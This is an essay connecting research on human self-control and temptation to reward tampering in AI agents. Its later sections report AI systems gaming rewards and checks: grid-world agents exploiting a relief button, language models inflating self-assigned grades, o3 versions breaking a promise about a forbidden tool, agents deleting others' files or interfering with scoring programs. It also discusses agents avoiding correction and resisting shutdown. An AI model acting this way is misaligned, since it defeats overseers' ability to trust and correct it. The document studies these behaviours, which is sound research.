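In *Everyday Temptations* (2012), Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues measured how often people resist desires in ordinary life. They gave BlackBerrys to 205 adults, mostly students, in and around Würzburg, Germany. The devices beeped seven times a day for a week. At each beep, participants reported any desire they had felt in the past half hour, whether it conflicted with their goals, and whether they had tried to resist it or had acted on it.

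Participants reported 7,827 desires, most often for food, sleep or drink, and about half did not conflict with anything. They tried to resist 42% of their desires. They acted on 70% of the desires they did not try to resist and on only 17% of those they did. Even among desires they rated "irresistible", the highest possible rating, they acted on only about a quarter of those they tried to resist.

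Hofmann, Vohs and Baumeister (2012), in *What People Desire, Feel Conflicted About, and Try to Resist*, broke the same reports down by type of desire. When participants tried to resist media such as social networking and email, they gave in 42% of the time, the highest rate for any type of desire. Desires for tobacco and alcohol were the weakest on average. This doesn't show that addictive cravings are mild, because smokers can usually have a cigarette before the craving becomes strong, and probably very few participants were severely addicted to anything.

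When people were very drunk, resisting a desire lowered the chance that they would act on it only from 66% to 55%. Yet drunk participants reported more conflict between their desires and their goals than sober ones, so they seem to have known that they should not act on those desires. This counts against explaining every failure as a judgement shift, although a rating on a handheld device is a crude measure of what somebody believes.

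In one study, people who scored high on a questionnaire about self-control were no better than others at resisting a desire once they tried. They had weaker desires and fewer conflicts, and they tried to resist less often. Similarly, *Beyond Resistance* (2026) cites an experiment in which people with high self-control ate more unhealthy snacks after a task that had required restraint.

Milyavskaya and Inzlicht (2017), in *What’s So Great About Self-Control?*, looked at whether resisting temptation helps people reach their goals over a longer period. They recruited 159 first-year students at McGill University, who each named four goals for the semester and then reported their temptations five times a day for a week. At the end of the semester, students who had felt more tempted overall had made less progress toward their goals, but how hard they had tried to resist was unrelated to their progress.

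One explanation is that people with good self-control rely on habits. In *Effortless inhibition*, Adriaanse and colleagues found that habits accounted for the link between self-control and eating fewer unhealthy snacks. *How Does Self-Control Promote Health Behaviors?* reports that Brian Galla and Angela Duckworth found the same for healthy eating, exercise and sleep. Galla and Duckworth suggest that people with good self-control arrange their surroundings so that good habits can form. For example, someone who never keeps biscuits at home doesn't have to decide each evening whether to eat them.

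Duckworth and her colleagues have proposed a general theory that a temptation is easier to deal with the earlier a person intervenes. Avoiding or changing a situation should therefore work better than looking away from the temptation, thinking about it differently or forcing oneself to resist. *Self-control and SAT outcomes* reports that, among nearly 20,000 American students preparing for a college entrance exam, those who used strategies such as keeping distractions out of sight practised more and scored higher than those who relied on willpower. The students chose their own methods, though, and those who used such strategies may already have been better organised.

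Experiments that assign people to a method give weaker support. Seffen, König and Dohle (2026), in *Self‐control strategies to reduce meat consumption*, sent daily tips for three weeks to German students who wanted to eat less meat. Some tips were about situations, such as choosing a restaurant with good vegetarian food, and others, sent to a second group, were about handling temptation in the moment. Both groups ate less meat, with no clear difference between them. All participants kept a food diary, and a comparison group that did only that cut its total meat consumption by about as much. The trial had only 156 participants, fewer than planned, so it could have missed a modest advantage.

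Students who received the tips about situations nevertheless felt they had made more progress than students who received the other tips. This is a reason for caution about Milyavskaya and Inzlicht's result, because their students also rated their own progress.

There is good evidence that people who succeed at self-control tend to face less temptation, but there isn't good evidence that telling people to avoid temptation works better than telling them to resist it. Different methods may suit different problems. Wenzel, Bürgler and colleagues examined 22 strategies across 14,067 everyday conflicts and found that eight were associated with success and three with failure (*Self-Regulatory Strategy Use, Efficacy, and Strategy-Situation-Fit in Self-Control Conflicts*, 2023).

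Even if people keep to a refusal mostly through habit and avoidance, reflection may have contributed earlier. A person who thought hard about drinking and then changed her route home to avoid the pub no longer needs to think about it. But she might instead take that route because she moved house, and neither a beeper study nor a survey would show which reason was the real one.

### Imagining the future in detail

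Psychologists have tried to strengthen foresight directly through episodic future thinking, in which people imagine specific events in their own future, such as a daughter's wedding, while choosing between smaller and larger rewards. This should lower k in the formula. The smoker in the example would have to lower her k from 1 to below 0.3 to choose the larger reward even at the party.

The effect on discounting has held up fairly well in further studies. A 2022 meta-analysis by Sophie Rösch and colleagues found that imagining the future made people moderately more willing to wait. In a 2016 study by Jeffrey Stein and colleagues, imagining the future also led smokers to smoke less in the laboratory.

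However, participants may have guessed what result the researchers hoped for. Jillian Rung and Gregory Madden showed in 2018 that people could often do this after reading a description of such an experiment. Longer trials are also less encouraging. Leonard Epstein and colleagues reported in 2022 that people at risk of diabetes who practised the technique for six months became more patient in their choices about money, but lost no more weight than a comparison group on the same diet programme. Vividly imagining the future seems to improve the decisions people make while they are doing it, but they can't do it at every meal.

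### The human cases side by side

People seem to keep to a refusal longest when they are seldom tempted. Most of the veterans thought badly of heroin and, once home, seldom craved it. Dieters often have equally firm opinions, but food tempts them several times a day. Portenoy's patient could turn on the current at any moment, and she was also in pain. These comparisons are rough, because researchers selected the people in each case differently and almost never asked them what they thought of the satisfier before they tried it.

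Judging well is also partly independent of being able to keep to the judgement. Students who would pay to be rid of TikTok have judged well but have no good way to act on it by themselves. Ainslie's pigeons could keep to a choice even though, as far as anyone can tell, they made no judgement about it.

| Mechanism | Where it seems to have helped | Where it failed or was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeing how one would change | Some people refused a permanent place in the experience machine. | Smokers who weren't craving underestimated their next craving. |
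| Judging by present values | Two of de Haan's patients felt that their stronger sex drive did not fit them. | The Tübingen patient thought it over and asked for more current. |
| Family, reputation and identity | Many former addicts and veterans gave these as their reasons. | Portenoy's patient lost interest in her family, though their pressure finally led her to seek help. |
| Keeping one's judgement during a craving | Very drunk people in Würzburg still saw that their desires conflicted with their goals. | Patients craving opioids overvalued a dose they would get five days later. |
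| Precommitment | Phone users set limits and mostly kept them, and more Philippine smokers quit after the offer of a contract. | Nine in ten of those smokers did not sign, and two thirds of those who did failed. |
| Personal rules | Students waited for larger rewards when choosing for a whole series of occasions. | People find exceptions, and one lapse can undo the rule. |
| Avoidance and habit | Veterans left most of heroin's cues behind in Vietnam. | Dieters can't avoid food, and students can't leave TikTok without losing touch with friends. |
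| Effortful resistance | People in Würzburg held out against 83% of the desires they tried to resist. | It did little for people who were very drunk, and most dieters don't keep the weight off. |
| Imagining the future | It made people more patient in laboratory choices. | It did not increase weight loss over six months. |

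## When a planning agent would leave its own reward signal alone

People who reject a drug on reflection still have to stick to that judgement, but theorists who study artificial agents usually leave this difficulty out. Their idealised agent predicts the outcome of each available plan, scores each outcome, and carries out the plan with the highest score. It has no cravings and never procrastinates, so whether it tampers with its own reward depends only on what it predicts and how it scores outcomes.

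Systems trained with rewards may work differently. Some hardly plan, and some may not represent reward as a goal. The systems in *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) learned to relieve a simulated need instead of doing their task.

### Three designs and one shortcut

Suppose a robot makes cups in a workshop. A camera points at the shelf of finished cups, and a program counts the cups in the picture and sends the robot that number as its reward signal. In an afternoon, the robot can either make 10 cups and receive a signal of 10, or tamper with the signal, make no cups, and receive 1,000. The robot understands how all of this works.

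Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish changing the program that computes the reward (function tampering) from corrupting the information the program receives (input tampering). The robot could rewrite the counting program so that it always returns 1,000, or it could hang a photograph of 1,000 cups in front of the camera. Everitt and colleagues give electrodes and drugs as human examples of function tampering, and virtual reality as an example of input tampering. So B-19's buttons were a form of function tampering, while Nozick's experience machine would be input tampering.

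What the robot does depends on its design. A reward maximiser chooses the plan p with the highest

E[r₁ + r₂ + … | p]

which is the total reward it expects to receive if it follows p. An observation maximiser chooses the plan with the highest

E[f(o₁, o₂, …) | p]

where o₁, o₂ and so on are the pictures it will see and f is its own rule for scoring them, here by counting cups. An outcome maximiser predicts the state of the world, s, and chooses the plan with the highest

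E[u(s) | p]

where u is its present utility function, a rule that gives each possible state a number according to how desirable it is. In the workshop, u counts the cups that actually exist.

| Design | Score for making cups | Score for faking the picture | Score for rewriting the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Observation maximiser | 10 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Outcome maximiser | 10 | 0 | 0 |

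Of the three agents, only the outcome maximiser makes cups. The reward maximiser will rewrite the program or hang up the photograph, whichever is easier. The observation maximiser will hang up the photograph, but it gains nothing by rewriting the program, because it scores the pictures by its own rule.

The robot leaves its reward signal alone even if tampering would satisfy it. The photograph might fool the robot too, so that by evening it would believe it had a thousand cups, or rewriting the program might also replace its goal with one that any outcome would satisfy. But the robot chooses beforehand, by counting the cups it expects to exist, and it expects tampering to leave the shelf empty. Its later satisfaction would add no cups to that count, and neither would raising the false signal to a million.

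Tomasik (2014), in an essay he calls speculative, suggests that the difference depends on whether an agent scores an action by the standards it has before acting or by those it will have afterwards. This explains why the outcome maximiser won't change its own goal, but it doesn't fully explain why the observation maximiser hangs the photograph, since that agent also judges by its present rule. To refuse both kinds of tampering, an agent must judge by its present goal, and that goal must be about the world rather than what the agent will see.

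### The delusion box

The photograph is a simple version of the "delusion box" that Ring and Orseau imagined in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). The box is a program that an agent writes for itself and that can alter the agent's observations before they reach it. Ring and Orseau modelled their agents on AIXI, a mathematical ideal that considers every computable world consistent with its experience and gives more weight to the simpler ones. No real computer could run AIXI, but theorists can use it to ask what an agent would do if it reasoned as well as possible.

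They argued that a reward-seeking agent would set the box to deliver the maximum reward, 1, for ever. Let P be the probability, in the agent's view, that the box exists, and r̄ the average reward it would get in a world with the box if it didn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most

P r̄ + (1 − P)

since a world without the box might, at best, supply the maximum reward anyway. So the agent will use the box at the latest when

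P > 1/(2 − r̄)

If the highest possible signal in the workshop is 1,000, honest work earns an r̄ of 0.01, and the robot needs to be just over 50% sure that tampering works before it will tamper. If honest work earned 0.9, the robot would have to be 91% sure. Good alternatives kept most of Lenoir's rats off cocaine, but a better reward for honest work only makes the robot wait until it is surer that tampering works, and it can become surer by exploring.

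Ring and Orseau reached similar conclusions about two other agents. One seeks a goal that it recognises from its observations, and will fake those observations if that is quicker than achieving the goal. The other tries to predict what it will see next, so it sets the box to show something monotonous. Only an agent that seeks knowledge has no lasting use for the box, because it learns nothing from observations it has written itself. Ring and Orseau argue for these conclusions but do not fully prove them.

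They also point out that the reward-seeking agent, unlike a human drug user, keeps its ability to reason, because it needs to fake only the reward and can leave the rest of what it sees alone. They found that if the environment can alter the agent's code, the best reward-seeking agent in a simple case behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to survive, since any change to its code could end the supply of reward. Such an agent would look after itself carefully, where Olds's rats pressed a lever until they were exhausted, and it would probably also resist anyone who tried to switch it off.

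### Goals about the world

Two other papers from 2011 proposed agents that would not simply seek reward. Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) argued that agents which maximise expected reward will often work against their designers, because people have goals other than a high reward signal. He proposed "value learners", which start unsure which utility function to maximise and learn about it from evidence that their designers specify.

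In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposes that an agent should first learn a model of the world from its actions and observations, and then calculate utility from the model. He compares this to his concern for his dogs. He can't see them as he writes, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he wants them to be happy. That gives him a reason to avoid anything that would mislead him about how they are.

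One of his examples shows how the reason works. An agent can see a switch that keeps the same setting for four steps and then takes a random one. The agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts the next setting, and it can replace what it sees with anything it likes. If it keeps watching, it is right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, so its average score is

3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.875

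If it replaces its observations it has to guess every time, and scores 0.5. So it leaves them alone.

Hibbard acknowledges that two examples don't prove the point for agents in general. The argument also depends on the world being somewhat unpredictable, because if the agent could predict the switch perfectly, it would lose nothing by blinding itself.

Hibbard proves that an agent with a good utility function won't exchange it for an easier one, provided that the agent changes itself only for a definite improvement and that nothing else can read or alter its program. The proof is by contradiction. A change of goals would be an improvement only if it led a later self to choose actions that the present utility function scores higher. But a later self that kept the present function would already choose the actions it scores highest.

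Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, had already argued less formally that almost all self-improving systems would protect their utility functions. He uses "drive" to mean a tendency that nearly any goal would produce, not a motivation like hunger. For example, a system whose utility function favors books would avoid becoming one that burns them, because fewer books would survive.

His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) describes three exceptions. A utility function might refer to itself, for example by rewarding the agent for storing a different one. It might take up so much memory that the agent would do better to delete the parts it never uses. Or the agent might gain by acquiring a visible desire for revenge, which would make others afraid to harm the agent.

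In the same talk Omohundro describes a chess robot that keeps a count of its wins. If its goal is to make that count as large as possible, it can skip the chess and increase the number, which he compares to a rat pressing a lever or an alcoholic taking a drink. He says a robot whose goal is to win actual games doesn't have that problem.

Mathematics alone doesn't determine which kind of goal an agent has. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI from rewards to a much wider class of utility functions over the agent's history of actions and observations, and proves that an optimal policy exists for them. Such a function could use the history as evidence about cups, as Hibbard's would, or simply count cups in pictures.

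### Where the refusal breaks down

The outcome maximiser doesn't tamper with its reward signal because its goal is about cups, but it might if its goal were partly about itself. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that some utility functions assign high utility to self-delusion itself. Basing utility on states of the world therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will avoid self-delusion, since those states include the agent's own condition.

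Even a small interest of this kind can be enough. Suppose the robot's utility is the number of cups plus w times its reward signal. Working is then worth 10 + 10w and tampering 1,000w, so it tampers if

1,000w > 10 + 10w

or w > 10/990, which is about 0.01. A robot that cares about a cup almost a hundred times as much as about a point of signal would still spend the afternoon tampering.

An outcome maximiser can also go wrong because its model of the world is wrong. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) observes that a learned model is always an approximation, and that its errors become errors in the utility the agent calculates from it. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* replies that bad models cause simpler disasters first. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

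That reply is only partly convincing, because a model can be reliable in daily use and still be wrong about what the goal depends on. If the camera has never shown a cup that wasn't there, the robot may have learned a model in which "cups on the shelf" means whatever makes the camera show cups. It could then hang up the photograph believing it was making cups. Everitt and colleagues make the related point that an agent's beliefs can track real progress on a task only if some of its possible observations would reveal that progress.

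Sometimes the agent isn't sure what its goal refers to. Hibbard gives the example of an agent that should keep John Smith healthy. It has to find matches for "John Smith" and "healthy" in its learned model, and it may find none. Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, adds that a goal that once matched may stop matching when the agent's model of the world changes, and that a clever agent might change the model on purpose.

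Value learners face a version of this problem. According to *Value learners & wireheading*, a forum post, Dewey's agent scores each possible future by the utility functions it would consider likely if that future came about. Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that its owner wants cups or pebbles. In an afternoon it can make 10 cups or collect 1,000 pebbles, and each is worth one point if the owner wants it. Asking the owner and then doing what he says is worth

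0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 505

Suppose that the robot can forge a message asking for pebbles, and that its learning rule treats every message as genuine. After reading the forgery, it would be certain that pebbles were wanted, so the plan is worth 1,000 by its later beliefs. By its present beliefs, the plan is worth only 0.5 × 1,000 = 500, and asking is worth slightly more. A sensible learning rule would also help, since a robot that recognised its own forgery would learn nothing from it.

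Everitt and colleagues discuss learning processes whose expected result is the same whatever the agent does. These remove the incentive to forge the message, but not the incentive to get information quickly. Such an agent might forcefully interrogate its owner about his preferences.

The refusal fails most completely when an agent scores the future by the utility function it will have after modifying itself. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) calls such an agent "hedonistic". A hedonistic cup robot would change its goal to one that an empty shelf satisfies.

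Something like this happened to Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s that could change its own rules and goals. Yampolskiy quotes Lenat's account of finding it "dead" in the morning. During the night it had changed its rules to rate making no errors as highly as making discoveries, and then avoided errors by doing nothing. To remedy this, Lenat put the code for judging success where Eurisko couldn't change it.

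Yampolskiy concludes that wireheading is still an unsolved problem for sufficiently capable self-improving machines, although many people believe such machines would choose not to do it. One of his reasons is that a superintelligent system could get round a barrier like Lenat's. That is a good objection to relying on barriers, but it applies less to an outcome maximiser, which has no reason to get round them. Eurisko is also weak evidence about ideal planners, because it probably didn't predict the effects of its new rule. His worry seems better founded as a doubt about whether anybody can build an outcome maximiser and be sure they have.

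### Protecting the wrong goal

An agent that won't tamper with its reward signal can still have a bad goal. If the cup robot's utility function counts anything cup-shaped, the robot may leave the camera and the program alone but fill the shelf with thimble-sized cups, which are too small for its owner to use.

Refusing to change a goal can even make a mistake permanent. Everitt and colleagues show this with a grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds. The designers want diamonds in the goal area, but by mistake the reward program at first rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the program. The agent can also step on certain tiles that switch the reward for rocks or diamonds between −1 and +1.

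| Design | What it does on the grid |
|---|---|
| Maximises future reward | Makes both rocks and diamonds pay, then collects both |
| Judges by its present reward function and foresees how a correction would change its later behaviour | Stays away from the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| Judges by its present reward function but plans as if its later self will share it whatever happens | Does not avoid the user, and collects diamonds once the user has corrected the program |

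The rock collector never gives itself an easy reward. It avoids the user because a later self with a different goal would do less of what it now wants, which is also why the cup robot leaves its own goal alone. Everitt and colleagues count this avoidance as tampering too, because the designers had assumed that the agent wouldn't walk around the user.

The agent that ends up with diamonds is easier to correct because it ignores the fact that its goal may change, but this also means it has no reason to guard a good goal against accidents. Everitt and colleagues say that the choice between these designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the goal or to be able to change it. Their guarantees also assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could read the function, the agent might have a reason to alter it to look cooperative, much as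 Omohundro's agent might acquire a desire for revenge.

None of these designs solves the problem of choosing the agent's goal. Everitt and colleagues say they leave this problem open, and Tomasik expects it to remain extremely difficult even if AI systems never deceive themselves.

### A person who refuses what a drug would make her want

Someone who refuses heroin because she doesn't want to live for it is reasoning much like the outcome maximiser. She may accept that she would be content afterwards but give that little weight, because she judges the outcome by her present values, and her children and her work would suffer. Parfit's young nobleman reasons the same way about his estates. Tomasik gives the same explanation for why people refuse the experience machine. Once inside, they wouldn't be troubled by what they had lost, but the loss matters by the values they hold when they decide.

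But people usually also want to feel good, which makes them more like the robot that gives its reward signal some weight. If the pleasure is great enough and they give up little else for it, their present values may favour taking it. Many of the people who accepted Hindriks and Douven's pill may have judged it exactly as an outcome maximiser would, using a utility function that included their own happiness.

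A second difference is that the robot's utility function stays the same until it acts, while a smoker's preferences may reverse. Judging by her present values protects her ten days before the party, but may lead her to smoke once she is there. The outcome maximiser's preferences don't reverse like this, so it can illustrate how people might decide to refuse, but not how they stick to that decision.

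The outcome maximiser reflects less than a person can. It wants to go on wanting cups, which is a desire about its own desires, but only because more cups will exist if it does. It never considers whether cups are worth making, and in that respect it is close to Frankfurt's wanton. A person can ask whether the things she values are worth pursuing, and sometimes she changes her values for good reasons.

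The same reasoning can protect an addiction. An outcome maximiser whose goal was already to take the drug would guard that goal, as Frankfurt's willing addict guards his craving, and would avoid anyone who might cure it.

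## Learning systems that can raise their own reward

Most reinforcement learning systems discover what a shortcut does by trying it, whereas an ideal planner knows beforehand. Whether these systems end up tampering with their reward therefore depends on what happens to them during training, and not only on which actions earn the most reward.

In 2018 Vahid Behzadan and colleagues worked out when agents playing the video game Snake would become "addicted" to a drug-like reward. Yuri Burda and colleagues rewarded agents for seeing things they couldn't predict, then gave them a television that showed unpredictable pictures and let them change the channel. The agents learned their actual task far more slowly, although some still succeeded.

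The television never ran out of surprises. A drive like hunger offers limited reward, because eating can relieve only as much hunger as there is. We might expect an agent with such a drive to satisfy it and then return to its work.

### A button that relieves every need

Chase Metoyer of Northeastern University tested this in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, using two small grid worlds. In the first, the agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In the second, it has 270 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. The reward for finishing at step t is 1 − 0.9t/T, where T is the step limit, so a quick success earns nearly 1. A failure earns 0.

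The agent also has three needs: to see something new, to pick something up and to open a door. Each need is a number between 0 and 1. It starts at 0.5, grows by a small fixed amount at every step, and falls when the agent does the relevant thing. The agent's total drive is the sum of the squares,

D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²

and at each step the agent earns whatever reduction in drive it has achieved:

rₜ = Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁

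For example, picking up the key at the start lowers one need from 0.5 to 0 and earns a reward of about 0.25. If the needs grow and nothing relieves them, the reward is negative.

In some runs, Metoyer turned one of the agent's seven actions, which otherwise did nothing, into a button that set all three needs to zero. Pressing it at the start gives the agent an immediate reward of 0.75 (3 × 0.5²). This is input tampering because the button changes only what the reward program reads.

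However often the agent presses, relief can't earn it more than 0.75 in an episode. Over n steps, the rewards for relief add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (Dₙ₋₁ − Dₙ) = D₀ − Dₙ

because every drive between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Dₙ can't be negative, so the total is at most D₀, which is 0.75. A second press only refunds what the agent has lost since the first one, as its needs grew back. If later rewards count for less, as they did in training, the total becomes

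D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γⁿ⁻²Dₙ₋₁) − γⁿ⁻¹Dₙ

Nothing subtracted here can be negative either, so the cap still holds.

An agent that keeps pressing the button and never reaches the goal therefore gets 0.75 at best. Metoyer found the shortest solution to 200 layouts of each task and calculated what an agent would earn by pressing once at the start, perhaps once more just before the end, and otherwise taking the shortest route. Even on the worst layout, it would earn 1.46. In an exact calculation on a smaller, simpler grid, the best possible policy likewise pressed once or twice and then reached the goal. On that grid, the button added only 0.012 to 0.048 to what the agent could earn by ignoring it.

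### Satisfied agents that never learned the task

Metoyer trained the agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used trial-and-error method, for two million steps per run. A run counted as solved if the agent succeeded at least 90% of the time near the end. In the table, normalisation is a common setting that rescales the feedback from each batch of experience.

| Task and setting | Solved with the button | Solved without it |
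|---|---|---|
| Key and door, slow needs, normalisation on | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Key and door, slow needs, normalisation off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Key and door, fast needs, normalisation on | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Key and door, fast needs, normalisation off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Key, door and ball, slow needs, normalisation on | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Agents solved the key-and-door task in 2 of 80 runs with the button and 71 of 80 without it. With normalisation on, agents that received only the reward for finishing solved it in 11 of 20 runs. Adding slow-growing needs raised this to 20. Adding the button as well, which let agents raise their own satisfaction signal, lowered it to 1, fewer than with no satisfaction signal at all.

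PPO failed to teach the agents to finish, even though the reward favoured finishing. When Metoyer replayed the trained agents, they collected 93% to 96% of the maximum reward available from relief, but their total reward was less than half of what they could have earned by finishing.

The agents with the button didn't behave much like addicts, either. A policy's entropy measures how unpredictable its actions are, and with seven actions it can't exceed 1.946. After two million steps in the key-and-door task, these agents typically had entropies between 1.84 and 1.94, so they were still acting almost at random. An agent acting entirely at random would press the button on about 14% of steps. These agents pressed it on 6% to 10% of steps when their needs grew slowly and on 19% to 27% when their needs grew fast. Olds's rats did little except press. Most of the agents wandered and picked up the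 key, but they opened the door in only about one episode in six.

Most of the agents that failed had never begun to learn the way to the goal. All but one of the 80 agents reached it at some point, typically within the first 30,000 steps, but of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only 7 had begun to learn the way there before they declined. Most of them are more like someone who always had snacks within reach and never learned to cook than like an addict who has stopped cooking.

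Metoyer offers an explanation but hasn't tested it. An agent acting at random presses about 91 times in a full episode, which keeps its needs low and probably earns it most of the 0.75 without any learning. The reward for reaching the goal comes rarely at first, and the constant small rewards for relief may outweigh it. Metoyer also tried only one value of the PPO setting that encourages randomness. With policies this close to random, a different value might have changed the result.

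### Charging for the button

Metoyer then made the agent pay for each press, with slow-growing needs and normalisation on.

| Charge per press | Runs solved | Presses per 100 steps | Typical episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 20 | 6.1 | 635 steps |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3 | 627 steps |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0 | 35 steps |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0 | 22 steps |

With a penalty of 0.1 points per press, an agent that pressed at random for a full episode would lose about 9 points, twelve times the most it could gain from relief, so random pressing was no longer good enough. In 7 of the 20 runs the agents still pressed at least once per episode, and they learned more slowly than agents with no button, but all of them learned. The penalty worked without requiring the agents to think differently about the shortcut, as the price of heroin may have done with veterans back in the United States.

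Metoyer had expected the opposite, predicting that agents penalized 0.1 would keep pressing and that only about 3 of 20 runs would succeed. Metoyer wrote down predictions before each round and later grouped them into 23 hypotheses. For most rounds, the file of predictions also has a digital fingerprint, but readers have to take Metoyer's word for when it was made. The results did not support 9 of the hypotheses. These included the predictions that needs which keep growing back would speed up learning, and that agents with the button would often learn the task first and lose it afterwards.

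Some of the failures concerned a different exploit. Without the button, some agents in the key-and-door task repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again, because each pick-up relieved a need. None did so when needs grew slowly, but 18 of 20 did at one of the fastest rates. Metoyer predicted that agents would also do this in the second task, but none kept doing it. A formula meant to predict how tempting the exploit would be also failed. So did the theory that agents got stuck because they discovered the exploit before the goal, since starting some of them in the room with the goal made no difference.

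The key-droppers look more like addicts than the button-pressers do. At the fastest growth rate, about half or more of their actions were attempts to pick something up or drop it. They relieved one need while the other two climbed to the maximum, so their reward for relief was between −1.27 and −1.54 per episode. Letting all three climb would have given them −2.25, so the habit was better than doing nothing but much worse than opening the door.

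None of this tests reflection, because the agents couldn't foresee what the button would do. PPO makes actions more or less likely according to how they turned out. It also learns to estimate how much reward to expect from the current situation, but it has no model that predicts where an untried action would lead, so the agents never compared a day of pressing the button with a day of opening doors.

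A planner that could make the comparison would have pressed once or twice and finished the task, even if it cared only about reward. In the cup workshop, by contrast, foresight led the reward maximiser to tamper, because tampering gave a hundred times as much reward as work. So foresight alone can protect an agent only when the easy reward soon runs out, as it often does with human appetites.

### Language models that set their own grades

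Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, studied a shortcut of the second kind. They start with a proof about an agent whose rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose it can always take some action that brings the full reward of 1, whatever the state of the world, while honest work brings at most r on average, with r below 1. Tampering for ever is worth

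1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

Working for one step, and then doing whatever is best, is worth at most

r + γ/(1 − γ)

The difference is at least 1 − r, which is above zero, so the best policy always tampers. Metoyer's button doesn't meet the condition, because it gives the full reward only once.

A language model that sets its own reward does meet it. Africa and Ting trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to judge whether film reviews were positive, do single-digit sums, and summarise news articles in one sentence. Each model was trained for 500 rounds under three arrangements. In the first, the model only did the task, and an outside measure of quality set its reward. In the second, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the third, the model's grade was its reward.

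The results were most extreme for Llama's summaries. When the grade Llama gave itself was its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the measured quality of the summaries stayed around 0.05. Quality was about 0.20 under outside grading. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average quality.

| Task | Inflation when the grade set the reward | Inflation when it didn't |
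|---|---|---|
| Summaries | about 0.92 | about 0.55 |
| Film reviews | about 0.20 | near zero or below |

Separating grades from reward therefore removed much of the inflation, but a lot remained in the summaries. Africa and Ting attribute the rest to overconfidence. Some of it may come from their scoring method, which measured how many words each summary shared with a reference summary, because a good summary can use different words. The difference between the two arrangements, about 0.37, is better evidence of the reward's effect.

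Models that inflated their grades didn't always neglect the task. Mistral still got about 75% of its sums right while grading itself too highly. Under the third arrangement, a model that did neglect the task lost no reward, because its answers earned none. Metoyer's agents, by contrast, gave up a reward they could have earned by finishing.

The models probably couldn't foresee the effect of a high grade, because they got the same instructions whether or not their grades counted. They gave higher grades when grades counted because training had reinforced high grades. Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model might work out what its grades are for and inflate them even when they don't affect its reward, for example to influence whether a company deploys it. Their experiment wasn't designed to detect this.

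### Acting on a belief about what earns reward

An experiment by the AI company OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models, comes closer to foresight. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, changed what models believed about their graders and watched whether their behaviour followed. They took two copies of a model and trained each on invented papers, news stories and textbooks. One copy read that graders reward style A, one way of writing a piece of code, while OpenAI's leaders prefer style B. The other copy read the reverse. The measure is

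(share using A when the grader rewards A) − (share using A when the grader rewards B)

A model guided only by OpenAI's wishes would score below zero, while one guided only by the grader would score well above zero.

The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from several stages of training, none of which had received safety training. Sensitivity to the grader tended to grow as reinforcement learning continued, while sensitivity to other authorities stayed fairly flat. In another test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool, then found it needed the tool to finish its task. Whether the late-stage model kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed that graders reward honesty or completed tasks. This belief made little difference to the early-stage model.

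These models had never been rewarded for the behaviour they had read about, and acted on an expectation of reward. Neither PPO in a grid world nor Africa and Ting's models needed to do that. A trained agent doesn't necessarily want reward, but some of these late-stage models behaved as though they wanted it. But they weren't tampering with anything, and the experiment can't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues also studied a version of o3 that the public never used, and safety training may change the result.

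### How often released models cheat

For models that people do use, the nearest current measure is how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to record cheating by AI agents on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it averages the share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios. The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Each model tried each variant of a task only five times, so the margins of error are wide. For Claude Opus 5.5, made by the AI company Anthropic, the estimate is 4.1%, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. Margins of that size are still too small to explain the gap between the highest and lowest rates.

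Cheating on a task is different from tampering with reward. In one scenario, somebody asked an agent to free up space in shared file storage, and it deleted a large file that another team was still using. The agent met the literal request in a bad way, like the cup robot that fills its shelf with thimble-sized cups, but it didn't touch anything that determined its reward. Gray Swan also counts interference with the program that scores the task as cheating, and this looks much more like tampering. Even then, a benchmark run doesn't train the model, so a successful cheat brings it no reward. At most, the model is repeating a habit that was rewarded during training, or pursuing a high score because that has become one of its goals.

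Carson Denison and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models trained on tasks they could game sometimes went on to tamper with their own reward. According to Faisal, Anthropic found in August 2026 that models that had learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

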